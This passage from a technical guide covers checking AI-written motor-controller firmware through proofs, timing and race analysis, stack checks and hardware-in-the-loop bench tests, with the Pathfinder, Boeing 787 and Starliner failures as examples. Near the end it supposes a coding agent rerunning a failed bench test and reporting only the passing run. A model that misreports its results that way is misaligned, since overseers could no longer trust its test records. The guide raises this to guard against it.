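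Once the model has proposed a certificate, it cannot change the conditions to be proved, and the system rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an extra assumption. In one example, a solver timed out on a condition that contained a cosine. The model's first two Lean proofs of that condition failed, one because it used the wrong name for a theorem, and Lean accepted the third.

The system verified 81 of 105 problems. It verified 63 without giving the model any feedback, 57 with only the solvers and 60 with only Lean. It verified 40 of the 51 problems that at least one of five earlier methods could handle. Together, the earlier methods had verified 19 of the 51 by their own standards, but only 11 of those 19 results held under the exact conditions. Some of the earlier methods had accepted approximate answers from a solver. The 24 unresolved problems are not necessarily unsafe, since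 the system may have missed a valid certificate.

All this starts from equations that someone supplies. If those equations leave out the motor loop's delay, the system could produce a valid proof that the loop is stable at a gain of 3 V/A, but the proof would not apply to the loop with its delay.

### Searching for violations

When nobody can find a certificate, an engineer can try falsification, which searches for a counterexample by pushing the STL margin described earlier below zero. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model for this search and found that information about what the signals meant helped it most. For a simulated car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, the model applied full throttle and no brake, and broke the requirement at once. For six of the 21 requirements, it found a violation in the first simulation of every run.

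For four other requirements, it found no violations in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each. A competing tool, FReaK, found violations of all four in every run, needing only 2.4 simulations on average for one of them. Two of the four concern the car's gear, which changes in whole steps, so small changes to the inputs often leave the margin unchanged and give the search no direction. Someone using only the language model might have concluded that all four requirements held.

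A search that finds no violation therefore doesn't prove that the controller meets the requirement, because it tries only some of the infinitely many possible inputs. If one input in a thousand causes a failure, 100 random simulations miss it about 90% of the time. A longer search doesn't help if the simulator leaves out the cause of the violation, as a motor model without the delay does. A report of such a search should state how many simulations were run, which inputs could vary and what delay the simulator used.

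### When the motor differs from its equations

The proof for the lower gain assumes an inductance of 100 µH. The Lyapunov function given above remains valid down to about 66 µH. The loop stays stable down to 25 µH, but proving this below 66 µH requires a different function. The margin is smaller at 1 V/A, where *g* is 0.5 for the example motor. One of the two motors that Pozo Fortunić and colleagues used has an inductance of only 32 µH, which would raise *g* to 1.56 and make the loop unstable. Firmware with a correct proof can therefore fail with a different motor, so a proof should cover a stated range of inductances.

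Most simple models also treat the machine as rigid, so they leave out the vibration of a flexible shaft or drone arm, which a delayed correction can amplify. If an arm vibrates 80 times a second, a 1.5 ms delay in the speed loop makes the correction arrive 43 degrees late in the vibration cycle. Pozo Fortunić and colleagues show that delay and limited motor response change both the frequency and the damping of a robot joint's vibration. Designers of these joints commonly assume that the motor delivers the requested torque at once.

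Wear and heat change the plant after release. Copper's resistance rises by about 30% between 20 and 100 °C, worn bearings add friction, and a chipped propeller shakes the arm. A proof can account for such changes if their limits are known, but it can't reveal a change that nobody thought of. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent tools check a foundation model's output wherever correctness can be specified formally. It lists the match between the abstract model and the real system as an open research problem.

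The code may also differ from the equations in the proof. A reviewer can check the most important numbers in a few minutes by reading the gain, cycle time and scaling factors from the final source code and recalculating *g* with the delay included. To test the program as a whole, an engineer can feed the compiled controller a series of errors and compare each command with the one the equations give. The series should include errors of both signs and some large enough to reach the voltage limit.

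## Checking timing, interrupts and shared data

The proofs described so far assume that every pass of the current loop finishes on time and that no interrupt changes its data partway through. Whether both assumptions hold depends on the final binary and the chip that runs it, so an engineer has to check them again whenever a coding agent changes the code.

### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is the longest it can take to run on a given processor, not counting interruptions by other code. Engineers either calculate an upper limit from the binary or measure the code on the chip and add a margin.

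Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, describe an open-source tool that does the calculation for two inexpensive microcontrollers. It divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run from start to end. For every loop, it needs a limit on the number of repetitions, which it derives from the code or takes from the programmer's annotations. It then adds up the clock cycles each block needs, and a solver searches for the most expensive path:

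$$\text{bound} = \max \sum_b c_b\,n_b$$

Here *c*<sub>b</sub> is the number of cycles block *b* takes, and *n*<sub>b</sub> is how many times the path runs it. The solver can use only counts that fit the program's branches and loop limits. If a loop runs at most 20 times and each pass runs either a 40-cycle or a 90-cycle block, the solver counts 90 cycles for every pass, or 1,800 in total, even if the real program can take the slow branch only once.

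Caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used instructions, widen the gap between the bound and the measured time. On the ESP32-C6, one of the two chips, a simple instruction takes 1 cycle, but fetching one that is not in the cache takes 347. The tool assumes the slow fetch wherever it cannot prove that the instruction is in the cache. For an image-processing routine, the bound was 2,266 cycles and the longest measured run took 1,867. For a sorting routine, the bound was 1,185,475 cycles and the longest run took 3,232. Each measurement used a single input, so part of that gap may come from slow cases that the test never reached.

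Every bound that the tool reported as sound was above the measured time. On the other chip, it flagged eight bounds as unsound, and five of them were too low. But the tool does not flag every error. Hölscher and colleagues measured the instruction costs themselves and warn that a mistake in them would silently affect every bound. A wrong loop limit could do the same, so a person should check any limits that a coding agent writes.

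Measuring execution time requires no processor model, but it covers only the runs that were measured. Suppose the current-control loop has three slow branches, each taken independently on one pass in 1,000. All three coincide about once in a billion passes, or once every 14 hours at 20,000 passes per second. A ten-minute test has roughly a 1% chance of recording such a pass. The longest observed time is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case.

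The same code path can also take different amounts of time to run. On the ESP32-C6, 14 extra cache misses add 30 µs, enough to push a 20 µs current loop past its 50 µs deadline. This can happen when telemetry code runs between two passes of the loop and replaces the loop's instructions in the cache. Placing the loop in internal memory that needs no cache avoids the problem.

Program memory, usually flash, can also be slower than the processor, which then has to pause (insert wait states). On the second chip, the MSP430FR5994, program memory keeps up with the processor only to 8 MHz. Doubling the clock speed therefore may not halve the execution time, and a time measured at one speed does not carry over to another.

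On a multicore processor, traffic from one core can delay another. A static tool must allow for the worst possible interference, while a measurement includes only the interference that occurred during the test. *Towards Deterministic Sub-0.5 us Response on Linux through Interrupt Isolation* (2025) measured how long one core took to respond to another. The delay stayed below 0.16 µs when the cores were isolated from other interrupts, but sometimes exceeded 2 µs on ordinary real-time Linux.

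### Response times

A task can have a short execution time and still finish late because more urgent tasks interrupt it. Its response time runs from the moment it should start until it finishes. If every task has a fixed priority, the longest response time *R* is the smallest solution of

$$R = C + \sum_j \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

*C* is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every higher-priority task *j*, which starts once every *T*<sub>j</sub> and runs for up to *C*<sub>j</sub> each time. The brackets mean rounding up, which gives the number of times task *j* can start during the response.

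In the example controller, the current loop takes 20 µs every 50 µs, the speed loop 100 µs every 1 ms, and telemetry 300 µs every 10 ms, listed from highest to lowest priority. Nothing interrupts the current loop, so its response time is 20 µs. For the speed loop, an engineer starts with a response time *R* of 100 µs. The current loop can start twice in that time, which adds 40 µs and raises *R* to 140 µs. It can start three times in 140 µs, so *R* becomes 160 µs, and four times in 160 µs, so *R* becomes 180 µs. The fifth start would come at 200 µs, so the calculation stops at 180 µs. For telemetry, the same steps give 300, 520, 620, 660 and 680 µs.

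These results also show that the code meets R8, which requires a telemetry message every 10 ms, give or take 1 ms. The code sends each message at most 680 µs after its timer signal, so consecutive messages are between 9.32 and 10.68 ms apart. Engineers call variation in the timing of a repeated event jitter.

Suppose a coding agent adds a 40 µs logging call to the motor's current-control loop. Each pass then takes 60 µs, but a new one should start every 50 µs. The processor begins the next pass as soon as one ends, so the speed loop and telemetry never run. The motor keeps its last requested current and does not respond to new speed commands. Even a watchdog timer, which resets a stalled processor, would not act if the current loop is the code that restarts the timer.

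Shorter logging calls can also cause trouble:

| Logging call | Current loop | Speed loop | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 µs | 180 µs | 680 µs |
| 15 µs | 35 µs | 345 µs | 1,690 µs |
| 25 µs | 45 µs | 1,000 µs | Never finishes |
| 40 µs | 60 µs (limit 50) | Never finishes | Never finishes |

With a 15 µs call, every task still finishes before its next start, but the calculation no longer guarantees R8. With a 25 µs call, the current loop meets its deadline, so a test of R3 alone would pass. However, if every pass takes its longest time, telemetry gets no processor time.

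The formula leaves out the time spent switching between tasks. In *Enabling Deterministic User-Level Interrupts in Real-Time Processors via Hardware Extension* (2026), an interrupt that went through the operating system's kernel took more than 800 cycles to reach its routine. At 170 MHz, 800 cycles take 4.7 µs, which would add almost a quarter to the current loop's 20 µs. The formula also assumes that no task waits for another to release shared data.

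Engineers have extended the formula to cover such cases, but Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProsaBuddy* that errors in pen-and-paper proofs of timing analyses can endanger critical systems. Their AI agents help researchers write proofs that the proof assistant Rocq can check.

### Data races

When the comparator in the example controller switches the outputs off, it also triggers an interrupt that records the fault, so that the current loop does not switch them back on. An agent might store that record next to an unrelated flag:

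```c
volatile uint32_t flags;         // one bit per condition

void comparator_interrupt(void) {
    flags |= OVERCURRENT;        // outputs must stay off
}

void telemetry_task(void) {
    send_report();
    flags &= ~REPORT_DUE;        // load, clear one bit, store
}
```

The processor typically executes the last line of the telemetry task in three steps, loading the flags, clearing a bit and storing the result. If the interrupt comes between the load and the store, telemetry overwrites the new fault bit with the old value. The current loop then switches the outputs back on, possibly into a short circuit. The keyword `volatile` does not prevent this. The engineering company Promwad explains in *GenAI for Firmware* that it stops the compiler from keeping an old copy of the value, but doesn't stop an interrupt from coming between the three steps.

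If the vulnerable gap lasts 2 clock cycles and telemetry runs 100 times a second, the gap is open for 200 of the 170 million cycles in each second. A fault at a random moment has a 1 in 850,000 chance of being lost. Two tasks that run from the same clock, however, may miss each other in every test and then collide regularly after someone adds a line of code elsewhere, because the extra line shifts their timing.

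Race analysis starts with a list of every variable that an interrupt routine shares with other code and that at least one of them changes. The engineer checks that no interrupt can occur partway through an operation on any of these variables. Reviewers can enforce this with a simple rule, such as allowing only one task to write each variable. Otherwise, the code must use an operation that the processor cannot interrupt, or disable interrupts briefly. An ordinary lock does not work because an interrupt routine cannot wait for the task it interrupted to release the lock.

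Disabling interrupts can delay the current loop or make it miss passes. If telemetry disables them only for the line that clears the flag, the loop starts a few cycles late at worst. If an agent disables them for the whole 300 µs task, about six passes come due in that time, but the processor typically keeps only one interrupt pending, so about five passes are lost.

Tools can do much of the search for race conditions. *Automatic Detection, Validation and Repair of Race Conditions in Interrupt-Driven Embedded Software* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lists suspicious pairs of operations and calculates inputs that reach them. It then runs the program on a simulated processor and forces the interrupt at the suspicious point. In an example from a serial-port driver, this reduced four warnings to two real races. One involved a workaround that runs only when the port misbehaves,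 so ordinary tests would rarely reach it. The tool found 190 races in nine programs, usually within minutes.

The tester chooses when the interrupt comes, so an emulator's unrealistic timing does not matter here. On a real board, a stress test can trigger the interrupt one clock cycle later in each trial until the trials have covered the whole task.

Language models can also help find races. *Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems* (He, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines static analysis with two AI agents, one that looks for races and one that checks whether they can happen. The system found 86.6% of the known faults in its test programs, and 92.3% of its reports were correct. It looks for races on one variable at a time, so it could miss the earlier fault in which an interrupt used a new angle with an old torque.

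### Stack overflow

The stack is the memory that holds the local variables and return addresses of running functions. If it overflows on a small microcontroller, it can overwrite other variables without any error message.

Stack use is highest when interrupts nest. Suppose telemetry needs 1,200 bytes, the speed loop 300, the current loop 200 and the comparator interrupt 100, all on one 2,048-byte stack. If each interrupts the one before, they use 1,800 bytes. Adding a logging call with a 256-byte text buffer to the current loop raises the total to 2,056 bytes, which overflows the stack, but only when all four overlap.

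Many compilers can report each function's stack use, and a tool can add these figures along the deepest chain of calls. Functions that call themselves need a stated limit, as loops do in timing analysis. Testers can also fill the stack with a known pattern and later check how much of it remains. As with measured execution times, this gives the largest observed use, not an upper bound.

### Priority inversion on Mars Pathfinder

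Priority inversion happens when an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one. Suppose telemetry locks the motor's speed data for 10 µs to copy it, and the speed loop needs the same lock. Waiting raises the speed loop's response time from 180 to 190 µs, which is harmless.

Then an agent adds a 700 µs task with a priority between those of telemetry and the speed loop. If this task interrupts telemetry while telemetry holds the lock, the speed loop must wait for the new task to finish and for telemetry to release the lock. The speed loop's response time rises to 1,350 µs, beyond its 1 ms period, even though the new task has a lower priority and never uses the speed data.

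Priority inversion caused resets on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft in 1997. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), written by the leader of its software team, describes a cycle that repeated eight times a second. A high-priority task distributed data from the instruments, and another checked that it had finished before the next cycle. A low-priority weather task sometimes held a lock that the distribution task needed. When medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock, the distribution task missed its deadline and the checking task reset the computer. The spacecraft kept the collected data, but the rest of the day's activities were delayed until the next day.

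The team repeated the spacecraft's activities in the laboratory while a tool logged task switches and locks, and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. The remedy was priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. In the motor example, with this change, telemetry would finish its copy before the new task could run, and the speed loop's response time would return to 190 µs.

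Computer scientists had published the method in 1990, as Jones and Reeves (1997) note, and the spacecraft's operating system supported it. But the supplier had turned it off by default in this function to improve performance. A coding agent that accepts library defaults can make the same mistake, so a reviewer should check every lock's setting.

The engineers had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it. It occurred only under heavy load. Reeves writes in *Priority Inversion* that before launch the team tested only up to the highest data rates it expected, but the actual rates on Mars were higher.

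### Evidence on the timing of AI-written code

In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim report a worst-case execution time of 8.6 ms and a jitter of 195 µs for firmware that GPT-4 wrote and AI agents helped improve. Without the agents, the figures were 12.8 ms and 345 µs.

The 8.6 ms is the longest time measured in the test runs, not an upper bound. It was measured in QEMU, an emulator whose timing differs from a real chip's. The software measured time with the operating system's tick counter, which often advances only once per millisecond, or once every 20 passes of the example's current loop.

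The reported jitter is a standard deviation, which can hide rare delays. If 999 of 1,000 runs took 2.4 ms and one took 8.6 ms, the standard deviation would be about 196 µs. A task that varied slightly on every run could have the same standard deviation. The largest deviation matters more when a task has to meet a deadline.

The figures suggest that the improved firmware ran faster in the same emulator. Such a test can reveal a task that hangs or is very late, but the figures do not show that either version would meet a deadline on a chip. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge this limit of emulation and plan tests on physical boards.

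Other recent studies don't fill this gap. The tests by Zhao and colleagues check outputs to the millisecond, but they also run in emulators. *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026) introduces 500 firmware problems with "hard real-time constraints", but checks the programs' function in a simulator. *RAC* (2026) includes 141 firmware tasks, some involving interrupts or caches. One of its examples, a program for fading a light with specified pulse times, passed based on compilation and static checks.

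*PLCWorld* (2026) tested AI-written programs for industrial controllers in simulated plants. Few of the failed programs succeeded when the time limit for the whole job was doubled, so most of them were not simply too slow. But the test did not change the deadlines within each job, which are more like the deadline of a current loop.

There is more evidence on concurrency. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested multithreaded Java programs written by 23 models, using a tool that tries the possible orders of execution up to a limit. The best model, GPT-5, solved 89 of 115 problems on the first attempt. Six of its programs contained races and two contained deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever. These rates don't carry over to firmware because Java threads differ from interrupts, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

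Practitioners describe similar faults but don't report how often they occur. The training company Ac6 reports in *Letting an LLM write embedded code* that models write wait loops with no limit and timeouts that count loop iterations instead of microseconds. Such code can work on the bench and then fail in the cold or after a change of clock speed.

### Measuring on the chip

A tester needs the final binary, the real board and a logic analyser or oscilloscope. For the motor controller, the procedure is as follows.

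1. **Mark each task.** The firmware sets a spare pin high when a task starts and low when it ends. For the current loop, the length of the pulse is the execution time. Pulses from the other tasks also include interruptions, which the tester subtracts to get the execution time. Response times run from the timer signal to the end of the pulse, because a task may have to wait before it starts.

2. **Correct for the measurement.** Writing to a pin takes 36 cycles on the ESP32-C6. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) measures the pins' own delay first and subtracts it from each interrupt measurement.

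3. **Apply more load than expected.** The tester runs the motor at full speed, sends commands faster than the flight controller would, requests the longest telemetry messages, and triggers faults while all three tasks are due at once. Some runs should start with an empty cache, and some should take place at the highest and lowest permitted temperatures.

4. **Capture a trace.** A recording of task switches, interrupts and locks shows why a pass took too long. It should run through the whole test, since the slow pass may not happen again. A 24-hour run covers 1.7 billion passes of the current loop.

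5. **Add a margin and recalculate.** With 25% added to all three execution times, the response times become 25, 250 and 1,000 µs, which just meets R8. This design therefore cannot afford a larger margin. No fixed percentage is safe for every program, so if a static bound is available and higher than the measured time plus the margin, the tester should use the bound.

6. **Keep the measuring code in the release.** Removing it changes the timing and the layout of the program in memory. Pathfinder's team left its logging tool in the flight software on the principle "test what you fly and fly what you test".

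Changes that preserve the program's behaviour can still alter its timing. *Embedded Rust or C Firmware?* (2026) compared two versions of the same industrial firmware, written in different languages. Both kept up with a sensor interrupt about every 134 µs, but the Rust version had less time to spare. After an agent regenerates code, the tester should first compare the new binary with the old one. If they are identical, the old measurements still apply. Otherwise, the nature of the change determines which checks to repeat:

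| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any difference in the binary | Execution times of all tasks, response times and stack use |
| New interrupt or shared variable | The above, plus race analysis and forced-interrupt tests |
| New task, lock or priority | The above, plus the longest time each task can wait for a lock |
| New compiler, compiler setting or clock speed | All of the above, plus a new static timing analysis |
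| New chip or memory | All of the above, with a new processor model |

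## Testing on the bench, then on the real motor and drone

Measuring execution times requires the real board but not the real motor. The next tests connect that board to a simulated motor, so a tester can repeatedly simulate a jammed propeller, a disconnected sensor or a shorted winding without burning anything. Speedgoat, which makes real-time test computers, recommends this in *Controller HIL for Electric Drive Systems* when the motor is not available yet or when testing at the limits could damage the hardware. Tests on the real motor follow in small steps.

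### The parts of an HIL bench

The bench test runs the binary intended for release on the example controller's real processor, with its real clock, converters and overcurrent comparator. The bench leaves out the inverter, the set of transistors that switches the 24 V supply to the motor's three windings. The PWM pins that would normally drive those transistors connect to a simulator.

On the MathWorks bench described earlier, the simulator is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. It returns voltages that imitate the current sensors and signals that imitate the shaft position encoder. A program on a desktop computer starts and stops the motor over a serial link.

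These imitation signals have to be accurate. If the board's converter divides a range of 0 to 3.3 V into 4,096 counts, one count is 0.8 mV, or 0.02 A with the example's sensor. A simulator output that is 8 mV too high adds 0.2 A to every reading. The same voltage must also reach the comparator. Some benches, such as PX4's, send sensor readings as numbers over a cable, so a simulated overcurrent would never reach the comparator that is supposed to stop it.

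A script sends speed commands in place of the flight controller, and a programmable supply powers the board. A recorder stores the simulated current and rotor position, the PWM signals, the messages and the supply voltage, using a single clock for all of them. With separate clocks, a tester could not tell whether the outputs switched off 5 µs or 50 µs after a short circuit.

### Why the simulated motor needs such short steps

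The controller computes a new voltage every 50 µs, but the transistors switch on and off within that time. If the simulator checked a PWM pin only once every 50 µs, it would find the pin either on or off and apply the full 24 V or nothing for the whole period. The simulated current would then jump by 12 A or not change at all.

Shorter steps reduce this error. If the simulator checks the pin at intervals of *h*, it can misjudge the moment of a switch by up to *h*, which changes the current by up to

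$$\Delta I = \frac{V}{L}\,h = 0.24\ \text{A per µs} \times h$$

To keep the error below the sensor's resolution of 0.02 A, *h* must be at most 0.083 µs, which means at least 600 checks per pass. The FPGA in the MathWorks example runs at 200 MHz, or one tick every 0.005 µs. MathWorks suggests lowering the clock rate to 2 MHz to speed up desktop simulation, and reminds users to restore the original value before loading the FPGA. At 2 MHz, a tick lasts 0.5 µs, long enough for an error of 0.12 A.

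The simulator's own delay also affects the test results. If it needs a full 50 µs to return the new current, the loop has two passes of delay instead of one, and the highest stable gain falls from 2 to about 1.2 V/A. Even the cautious gain of 0.5 V/A, which settles in 0.35 ms with the real delay, would fail R2 on this bench. After a 10 A change, the current would still be 1.25 A away from the request at 0.5 ms. An engineer who then lowered the gain would be changing good code to compensate for the simulator's delay.

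A simulator can also fall behind real time, for instance when adding friction or heating to the model makes the equations take too long to solve. The bench should count these overruns, and the tester should discard any run that contains one.

### Comparing the simulated motor with a real one

The MathWorks project has default motor values, which the tester can replace with figures from a data sheet or measurements of the actual motor. Measurements are better because the data sheet describes a typical motor. The tester should take the first measurements using a laboratory supply or a proven controller, not the new firmware.

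Applying a steady voltage with the rotor clamped and measuring the current gives the motor's resistance. The voltage the motor generates at each speed can be measured at its terminals while an external drive spins it. The time it takes to coast to a stop depends on friction and inertia.

Inductance needs to be measured at more than one current because it can fall at high current. If it stays at 100 µH, a 24 V pulse of 80 µs raises the current to about 19 A. A result of 23 A would fit an inductance that halves above 15 A. A pulse that only reaches 5 A would not reveal this drop, and the simulated current would then rise too slowly in the tests meant to approach the 30 A limit.

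Once the model's parameters have been fitted, the tester applies the same voltages and loads to the real and simulated motors and compares their currents and speeds. This comparison must use different recordings from the ones used for fitting, or it only shows that the fitting worked. The tester then subtracts the remaining difference from the error limits used on the bench. R2 allows an error of 1 A, so if the simulated current can be wrong by 0.3 A, a bench test of R2 should pass only if the error stays within 0.7 A.

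The motors the controller will drive vary, so the tester should repeat the most important tests with the lowest and highest inductance, with cold and hot windings, and with new and worn bearings.

The current sensors need their own calibration. In the MathWorks example, the user runs the motor, averages the converter's readings to find the offset, enters it in a parameter file, and rebuilds the program. On an HIL bench, this procedure measures the offset of the simulated sensor. The real sensor will have a different offset, and entering it the same way would change the binary after the tests. Storing the offset in memory separate from the program avoids this.

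Before the real tests start, a controller known to be bad should also be run on the bench to confirm that it fails. The earlier gain of 3 V/A is a good choice. If firmware with that gain passes, the bench's model is missing the delay.

### The test programme

The tests below start with ordinary operation and then move to faults, because a controller that oscillates in normal use would also fail many of the later tests. The tester would then waste time looking for the problem in the fault response.

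| Test | What the bench does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Requests current changes of up to 10 A at several speeds | R2, R3 and R8 hold throughout |
| Limits | Applies full speed and load, a motor above 100 °C and a shorted winding | R1 and R6 hold |
| Sensor loss and frozen values | Withholds readings, then repeats one value | R4 holds, and the controller also detects the frozen value |
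| Supply dips | Lowers the supply by varying amounts for varying times | R1 holds during the dip and the recovery |
| Bus errors | Drops, corrupts, repeats and delays speed commands | R5 holds, and no corrupted command changes the speed |
| Resets in motion | Resets the chip at random moments while the motor turns | Outputs stay off during start-up, then the motor restarts or stays off as specified |
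| Long runs | Repeats whole flights for days | All requirements hold, and memory use does not grow |

The limit tests will expose the weakness in the overcurrent protection noted earlier. At an inductance of 50 µH, a comparator that trips at 28 A acts too late to keep the current within R1. Lowering the trip level to 27 A keeps the peak at 29.4 A.

From the third row on, the tests use fault injection, deliberately causing sensor, power or communication faults to see how the code reacts. Tests on either side of a limit are the most useful. Under R4, the controller must keep the outputs off after 20 passes without a reading, so the bench should withhold 19 readings and check that the motor resumes, then withhold 20 and check that it does not. The fault should also begin at many different points within a pass, since the code may handle a sensor that fails just after a reading differently from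 one that fails just before.

A frozen sensor is harder to detect than a missing one. Suppose the reading sticks at 10 A and the requested current rises to 12 A. The controller receives a new reading on every pass, so R4 never applies. It keeps computing an error of 2 A and raising the voltage until the comparator cuts the outputs off. The code has obeyed R4, so the requirement itself needs another sentence. The currents in the three windings normally add up to zero, so one remedy is to put a sensor on each winding and have the controller check that the readings do too.

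Supply dips are most harmful when they end. While the supply is at 12 V, a controller that assumes 24 V may command 18 V, get only 12, and keep increasing its integral term to make up the difference. When the supply recovers, the motor suddenly receives far too much voltage. A test that stops recording when the dip ends will miss this. R1 to R8 contain no rule for supply dips beyond the general current limit, so a person has to decide what the motor should do, preferably before the test, because otherwise the tester may accept whatever the code does.

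R5 gives clear test values for bus errors, meaning faults on the link between the flight controller and the motor controller. The motor should still be running after a 240 ms gap in the speed commands and should be stopping after a 260 ms gap. A less obvious fault occurs if the flight controller crashes and its communication circuit keeps sending the last command. Every message then looks valid, and R5 never applies. A counter in each message would let the motor controller detect the repetition.

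The controller also has to be in the right state when the fault occurs. *Fly-Away after ELRS Failsafe*, a post on an ArduPilot forum, describes a model aircraft whose motors stopped when its builder turned off the transmitter on the bench. On the second flight, the aircraft lost its radio link, sped up, climbed and began to circle. The builder did not know why. Whatever the cause, firmware often reacts differently on the ground and in flight, and R5 and R6 require it to. An HIL bench can put the controller into its flight state and spin the simulated motor before it cuts the link.

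A reset while the motor is turning exposes a conflict between requirements. After a reset in the air, the controller may have lost the record that the pilot armed the drone, and R7 then keeps the motor off. Restart time also depends on the chip. Zhao and colleagues measured the time from power-on to the start of the application at about 4 µs on one family of microcontrollers and 402 to 502 ms on another. A drone that loses one of its four motors for half a second may already have flipped over. After restarting, the code also has to find the position of a rotor that is still turning.

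Many emulated tests don't check what happens during start-up. Zhao and colleagues set the test clock to zero when the application starts, which makes results comparable across chips, but the test would still pass if a motor pin briefly went high before then. On the bench, the recorder should therefore run from the moment the power comes on.

### Long runs and the Boeing 787

The microsecond clock in the earlier gyroscope fault returns to zero after 71.6 minutes, and a 32-bit millisecond counter does so after 49.7 days. A software counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directive in the Federal Register (2015). The control unit then went into a failsafe mode and stopped supplying electricity. The directive does not give the counter's time unit, but a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths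 of a second overflows after 248.6 days.

The aircraft has four of these main units, one for each engine-mounted generator. If all four had started at the same time, they would have shut down together, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would have lost all its alternating current. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single error that defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be separate. A drone with four identical motor controllers has the same weakness, because connecting the battery starts all their clocks at the same moment.

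Boeing found the fault in a laboratory. The FAA first required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of work and cost $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced that routine with new software.

An engineer can test for such a fault without waiting 248 days by listing every counter in the source code and using a debugger to start each one ten seconds before its limit. The gyroscope fault would then appear within ten seconds. For counters that start together, the engineer should set them to the same value in all four controllers and run the controllers side by side.

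This method only works for counters that somebody has found. Long real runs are still necessary to catch slower problems, such as memory that the program reserves and never releases, or small rounding errors that add up over days.

### What to record, and when to discard a result

For each run, the recorder should store the injected fault, when it began, the controller's state and the reason for any reset. It should also store the binary's identity, the test script's version and the values in the motor model, because nobody can repeat a failure without them.

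Tests must be judged by the simulator's current, not the controller's own reading. If a scaling error makes the controller read 10% low, it reports 27 A when the motor carries 30 A.

Recording one signal at full speed, with a two-byte sample every microsecond, takes 173 GB a day. Storing only the highest and lowest values from each 50 µs pass takes 7 GB a day and still catches every peak in the samples. The recorder can also keep every sample for a few milliseconds around each fault.

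A script should compare the recording with limits written down before the run. The result does not count if the simulator overran or if the injected fault never reached the board. For example, a relay sometimes sticks, and the sensor it was meant to disconnect stays connected.

A test failure counts even if it does not recur. The slow pass in the earlier timing example occurs about once in 14 hours, and a data race can be rarer. If a coding agent runs the bench, it should not be able to repeat a failed test and report only the successful run.

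### What a clean record proves

Suppose the controller runs for *n* hours without a failure. If failures come at random with a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of such a clean run is *e*<sup>−λn</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test runs for *n* hours without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. A clean run of 3,000 hours, or 125 days, therefore supports a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. That may be enough for a prototype, but if a company sells 1,000 such drones and each flies for an hour a day, the fleet could still average one failure a day.

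Life-critical systems often need failure rates around 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same formula, showing such a rate would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made this point in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, with a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of such a system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

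Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For six real programs, they estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years just to find the last bug that had to be removed. The other is to have several versions of the program vote, and to calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying theirs. This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Testers could run such a system for 100 years and probably never see two versions fail together, even if joint failures were a thousand times more common than the assumption predicts.

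According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. Bench testing is therefore good evidence against frequent failures, but the argument against rare ones has to rest on proofs, analysis and a design that tolerates errors.

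Even the modest claim holds only if the test hours resemble real use, the tester can see every failure, and all the hours were run on the same binary. These conditions are easy to break. If the test finds a bug and an agent repairs it, the hour count for the new version restarts at zero, unless someone can show that the change could not have introduced another fault.

For firmware, the weakest assumption is that the failure rate is constant. Ten benches can collect 3,000 hours by running for 300 hours each, but none would run long enough to overflow a millisecond counter, which takes 1,193 hours. Likewise, 9,000 simulated flights of 20 minutes add up to 3,000 hours, but if each starts with a fresh power-on, none reaches the fault at 71.6 minutes. The formula would give the same reassuring number in both cases.

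In EmbedGym, Zhao and colleagues compared an emulator with real boards on 30 tasks, using one passing and one failing program for each. Of the 60 programs, 59 behaved the same on both, including all 30 that passed in the emulator. By the same arithmetic, with no failures among those 30, the share of passing programs that would fail on a board could still be as high as 10%. None of the programs tested was a fast motor loop.

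The results disagreed only on the compass program described earlier, because the clone chip on the board hid the program's fault, so a real board is not always the stricter test. The tester should record the exact markings of every chip on the board and repeat the relevant tests when the purchasing department switches to a cheaper supplier.

### One uninterrupted run

Separate tests can all pass while the system as a whole fails. In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew toward the International Space Station. The capsule copied the mission time from its rocket before the rocket had set its clock for launch, so the capsule's clock was 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule operated as if it were in a different phase of the flight and burned so much fuel that it could not reach the station.

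Boeing had tested the mission in segments, and its joint test with the rocket's systems ended at separation. The company later acknowledged that the error would have appeared if that test had continued to the capsule's first engine burn. While the capsule was in orbit, engineers rechecking the software found a second error, in the thruster commands for jettisoning the service module. It could have made the module and the capsule collide, and the team corrected it before landing.

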